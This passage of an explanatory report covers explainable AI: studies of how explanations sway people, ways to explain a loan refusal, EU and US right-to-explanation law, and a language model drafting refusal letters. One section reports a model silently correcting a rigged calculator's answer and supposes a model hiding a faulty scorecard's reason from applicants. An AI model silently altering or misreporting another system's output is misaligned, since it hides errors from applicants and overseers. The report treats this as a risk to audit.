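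Participants in both studies received only correct advice. When advice is always correct, anything that makes people agree with the AI improves their decisions, including an explanation that would be just as persuasive if the advice were wrong. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, the standard model also did slightly better with explanations, while the biased model remained harmful.

Greater agreement with a model can still be worthwhile overall if the model is usually right. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with lay people, written explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points more than predictions alone did when the network was right, and lowered accuracy by 6.5 points more when the network was wrong. So written explanations give higher average accuracy than predictions alone if the network is right more than about 58% of the time, and this one was right 83% of the time. But that calculation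 counts all mistakes as equally bad, and missing a melanoma is much worse than worrying about a harmless mole.

The successful explanations also tended to suit the task and the reader. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports that diagnosis improved with explanations in dermatologists' own terms. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the particular X-ray than with ones based on typical examples. It also cites research in which less experienced clinicians benefited most and experts did not benefit significantly.

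A simple model may help because people can learn it from its weights, which nobody could do with a boosted-tree model. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Participants who had seen the model's two weights on earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to the model's, probably because they had learned what a bathroom and a square foot were worth.

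It also matters whether people make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. In the apartment experiments, visible weights were no longer a disadvantage when participants gave an estimate first. Xu and colleagues recommend that people commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. When physicians saw the AI's suggestion and its written explanation first, the share classed as fully deferential was 19 percentage points higher. This measure is rough because it counts any physician who got every case wrong that the AI got wrong, and each physician saw only two or three such cases.

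### Would people understand a general-purpose model any better?

None of these experiments compared people's understanding of decisions by a specialised model and a general-purpose one. Colin and colleagues compared people's understanding of features in the two kinds of image model, but recognising a feature is very different from judging a diagnosis. Xu and colleagues came closest to comparing people's understanding of decisions, but they varied the source of the explanation, and the diagnosis always came from a specialised model.

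A direct comparison would need a specialised model and a general-purpose one that do the same task and make the same mistakes, because people's decisions depend heavily on whether the advice is right. Researchers would also have to control the format of the explanations. A general-purpose language model normally gives explanations in fluent prose, while a scorecard comes with a column of numbers. If people found the language model more convincing, the prose might be the reason, so each model would need both a written explanation and a chart.

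## How can a model's decision be explained to the person it affects?

Different people ask different questions about the same decision. Someone turned down for a loan wants to know why, and what to change before applying again. A clinician needs to know whether to trust a prediction about a patient, while the manager who runs the system cares more about which kinds of case it gets wrong. A court may have to decide whether the lender's rule was lawful, which can require the records of thousands of other applicants. Ramachandram and colleagues point out that most regulations on AI transparency don't define a sufficient explanation or specify how to evaluate one.

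The additive loan model makes a good test case because its sum is so easy to follow. It gave an applicant with high card use, missed payments and a long credit history a 35% chance of default. Suppose the bank refuses anyone above 20%, which corresponds to a score of about −1.39. These are the results for four applicants who all have long credit histories:

| Other characteristics | Score | Chance of default | Decision |
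|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | −2.6 | 7% | Approve |
| High card use | −1.7 | 15% | Approve |
| Missed payments | −1.5 | 18% | Approve |
| Both problems | −0.6 | 35% | Refuse |

The bank could explain the refusal in the last row in at least four ways.

### Ranked reasons

Lenders usually give a short list of the factors that counted most against the applicant, often called reason codes. The bank can make this list by sorting the applicant's Shapley values, which compare each term with the average, and replacing the largest with standard phrases. Here missed payments (+0.88) come first and high card use (+0.63) second. The long credit history lowered the score, so it isn't a reason for refusal.

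The order of the reasons depends on the comparison group. The official commentary on US credit rules accepts a comparison with all applicants or with those who only just qualified. In this example, the applicants who only just qualified are in the third row, and all of them have missed payments but not high card use. Compared with that group, the refused applicant's missed payments add nothing and the high card use adds 0.9, so the bank would give high card use as the only reason. Both lists are accurate, but an applicant given one wouldn't know about the other.

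The standard phrases can also leave out a lot. The commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. In a 2023 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency responsible for these rules, objected to some vague phrases. It thought "purchasing history" would probably not be specific enough if a lender cut someone's credit because of the kinds of shop they used.

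Even a precise list doesn't tell the applicant how much improvement would be enough.

### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the applicant's data that would have led to approval. To find one, a computer looks for the altered application x′ that minimises

cost(x, x′), subject to: chance of default for x′ ≤ 20%

where x is the original application and the cost measures how big the change is.

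Suppose card use adds 0.01 to the score for each percent of the credit limit in use, and the applicant owes $9,000 on a $10,000 limit, so this term adds 0.9. To bring the total down to −1.39, the term has to fall to about 0.11, which means reducing the balance to about $1,100. Giving the applicant that figure is much more useful than citing "high card use", because someone who paid off half the balance would still have a 26% chance of default and be refused again.

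The table shows another valid answer, since the bank would also have approved the applicant without the missed payments. This answer is useless as advice because the applicant can't undo missed payments, but it matters a great deal if those payments belong to somebody else with the same name.

With more variables, the number of answers can grow quickly. If a model had ten yes-or-no variables and any five improvements were enough, there would be 252 sets of five. The bank has to choose which to mention, and its choice depends on how it measures the difficulty of each change. Paying off $7,900 may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another, and the formula can't account for this difference without that information.

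A counterfactual also describes the model as it was on the day of the refusal. If the bank changes its model while the applicant spends a year paying off the card, the advice may no longer work. The advice also concerns the score rather than the risk itself. An applicant who moved the debt to a relative's card would get a better score but be no more likely to repay.

### Similar borrowers

The bank could instead tell the applicant what happened to past borrowers with similar records, for example that eight of the 20 most similar borrowers defaulted. Most people would find this easier to understand than a score.

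It's weak evidence, though. With only 20 borrowers, the true default rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. The bank also has to decide what "similar" means, and a search that included age or postcode might find a different 20. If the bank had always enforced the 20% limit, it would have no past borrowers like this applicant.

The comparison with past cases doesn't faithfully explain the additive model either, because that model adds up three terms without looking up individual borrowers. The eight defaults might justify the refusal, but the model didn't calculate it from them. Such a comparison can be faithful for a model that predicts from past cases, such as the altered version of TabICL that averages earlier applicants' outcomes.

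A clinician might reasonably want to see similar scans with known diagnoses, but in the skin cancer experiment, similar images made lay people more likely to follow wrong advice.

### A plain statement of the model's limits

The bank could also explain how often the model is wrong. Out of 100 applicants with a 35% chance of default, about 65 would repay, so the bank turns away more good borrowers than bad ones in this group. It could add that the model's prediction doesn't depend on why someone missed a payment. A person who was in hospital at the time would then know to mention that in an appeal.

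Such a statement is most useful to managers and clinicians, who see many cases and can learn when to be careful. It doesn't give the particular reasons for a decision, because everyone with the same score gets the same statement.

None of the four would be enough on its own, but a letter can combine them in a few sentences:

> Our model estimated a 35% chance that you would default, and our limit is 20%. The main reasons were missed payments and high card use. If you had owed less than $1,100 on your card, we would have approved the loan. The model's data doesn't include why you missed payments. If there was a good reason, or if our records are wrong, you can ask a member of staff to review the decision.

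### A €10 phone contract in Vienna

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires something close to this letter for some decisions. People can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

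A mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight in her score. But the information she received, including the score, suggested her credit was very good.

A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to disclose the scores the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

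The CJEU held that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. A complicated system doesn't excuse the company from this duty. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different data would have changed the result.

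The words "actually applied" mean that the law requires an explanation to be faithful to how the score was produced, so a plausible one isn't enough. Dun & Bradstreet also has to explain any difference between the rating that led to the refusal and the one it disclosed to CK. But a customer can't easily check a short explanation, which is why the expert wanted the other scores.

Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give that material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer can see. A judge could therefore compare CK's score with other people's even if CK never sees theirs. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU ruled that EU law doesn't allow this.

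The operator sent the refusal, but the scoring company had the duty to explain it. This follows from a 2023 ruling about the German company SCHUFA. Mondaq's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* explains that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. If a loan officer actually weighs each application, the applicant may not have a right to this explanation.

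### Article 86 and its uncertain start

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision isn't fully automated. People can ask an organisation that used a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers credit assessment and hiring, among other uses. It doesn't cover AI that is high-risk because it is part of a medical device, so a patient couldn't use it to ask about a tumour detector. It also applies only if EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

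It isn't clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not amend it. But the Omnibus did postpone the high-risk duties and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. For credit assessment, the classification rules now apply from 2 December 2027, so a bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

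Even after that date, the Act's exemption for older systems, if read literally, would also free a bank with an old scorecard from Article 86. For now, a refused applicant in Europe has a stronger claim to an explanation under the GDPR than under the Act.

### Refusal notices in the United States

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, entitle applicants to the specific, principal reasons, so a lender can't just reply that the applicant's score was too low. According to the CFPB's 2023 circular, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so American law also requires faithfulness. In an earlier circular, quoted by ABA Banking Journal (2022), the CFPB rejected the excuse that a lender's technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand".

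The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. It didn't dispute their content in its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), and withdrawing guidance doesn't change Regulation B, which still requires lenders to give specific reasons. The agency amended Regulation B in 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* don't concern adverse action notices. Liput (2026) reports in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the agency issued a new circular in May 2026, again telling lenders that using an uninterpretable model doesn't excuse them from giving specific reasons.

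Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B no longer allows a claim based on a rule's effects alone. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains that applicants must instead prove in court that the lender intentionally treated people differently. A bank that approves 28% of women and 40% of men would once have had to justify its rule, but that gap is no longer enough for a claim under Regulation B. Refusal letters wouldn't reveal intent, since each one covers a single applicant.

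Applicants also need to be able to correct mistakes. If a consumer report contributed to a refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it (PYMNTS, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027, requiring banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that AI used to refuse a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct errors (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state has also adopted rules on when a company can decline a request for human review (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

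### Who finds compliance easier with a specialised model?

A simple single-task model makes compliance much easier for the bank, whose staff can read the reasons from the sum and calculate the $1,100 on paper. With boosted trees, they need SHAP for the reasons and a computer search for the counterfactual, but the search is manageable because the application has a fixed set of columns.

A general-purpose language model that reads applicants' letters is harder to explain in this way. The bank can delete a sentence about missed payments and run the model again, but the deletion may also change the letter's tone or stop a later sentence from making sense. There are endless ways to rewrite a letter, so "the smallest change" has no clear meaning. Most of this difficulty disappears if the bank uses the language model only to fill in a form and makes the decision with a scorecard.

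A fixed formula also helps regulators and judges, who can apply it to other people's records to check whether the company really used it.

A model that is easier to explain helps the applicant only if the company shares the explanation. CK's credit score came from a specialist company that described its method as equal weighting, which sounds very simple. She still couldn't find out why she had been turned down, because the company withheld information and what it did provide didn't match the refusal. The phone operator may not have known the reasons either, since it had bought the score from that company.

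### A language model writes the letter

A bank could give a general-purpose language model the scorecard's terms and ask it to write to the applicant. This is appealing because the model can use the applicant's own language and answer follow-up questions, while the decision still comes from a scorecard that staff can read.

But the bank now has a second system to check. Suppose the language model receives the three terms and writes:

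> You were refused mainly because you missed payments, which suggests you have trouble managing money. Your long credit history also counted against you. Paying off half of your card balance would lead to approval.

The first sentence gives the right main reason but adds a judgement about the applicant that isn't in the data. The second reverses the effect of the credit history. Acting on the third would cost the applicant $4,500 and lead to another refusal.

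Language models sometimes change what another system has given them, as when Claude Opus 4.6 silently corrected the rigged calculator's answer. If a faulty loan scorecard penalised people for paying early, a language model writing to an applicant might leave out that reason or replace it with a more sensible one. The applicant would then not learn about the fault, so nobody would complain about it.

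Fluent prose can make such errors more persuasive, as it did in the skin cancer experiment. Even if each statement has only a 1% chance of being wrong, about 3,900 of every 100,000 four-statement letters will contain a mistake. Under the American standard, a letter that cites a factor the scorecard never used is inaccurate, even if it is well written.

This use of a general-purpose model is unusually easy to audit, because the scorecard provides the right answer. A separate program can extract every reason from the letter, along with its direction and any figures, and compare them with the original terms. It should flag anything the letter adds, such as the remark about managing money, and any important term it omits. Liput advises lenders to document how they turn a model's outputs into explanations, so that reviewers can check the reasoning independently.

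A more cautious bank could have its staff write one approved sentence for each possible reason and let ordinary software fill in the figures. The letters would be duller. The language model could still translate the approved sentences in advance, when someone has time to check them.

### Testing whether an explanation worked

A bank can best test whether its explanation letters work by giving people a task that requires using the explanation. Asking people if they liked the letters won't show this, because their confidence and trust don't reliably show how well they understand.

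After reading a letter, participants could try to predict which of several other applicants the bank's model would approve. Half of these applicants should be approvals, because if 80% were, someone who always answered "approve" would be right 80% of the time without understanding anything. To compare two letters, the bank could send each one to a different group of 200 people. If 75% of one group and 60% of the other answered a question correctly, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

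Testing prediction alone isn't enough, because in the apartment experiments the people who were best at guessing the model's predictions were no better at rejecting its mistakes. A second test should therefore include errors. The researchers could put someone else's missed payments in a participant's file, or give a participant a letter in which the credit history counts the wrong way, and see who notices. Some files should contain no errors, since otherwise a person who objects to everything would get a perfect score.

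In the third test, each participant would contest a decision by writing an appeal, and a reviewer who didn't know which letter the participant had received would judge whether the appeal identified a real problem. This test comes closest to the law's purpose, because the CJEU held that the right to an explanation exists mainly to let people express their views and challenge the result. A good letter should help people with a strong case win and save people with a weak one the trouble of appealing.

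Banks can also test their explanations by tracking real applicants who follow the advice. If people pay their card balances down to $1,100 as advised, apply again and are refused again, the explanation has failed, even if they found it clear.
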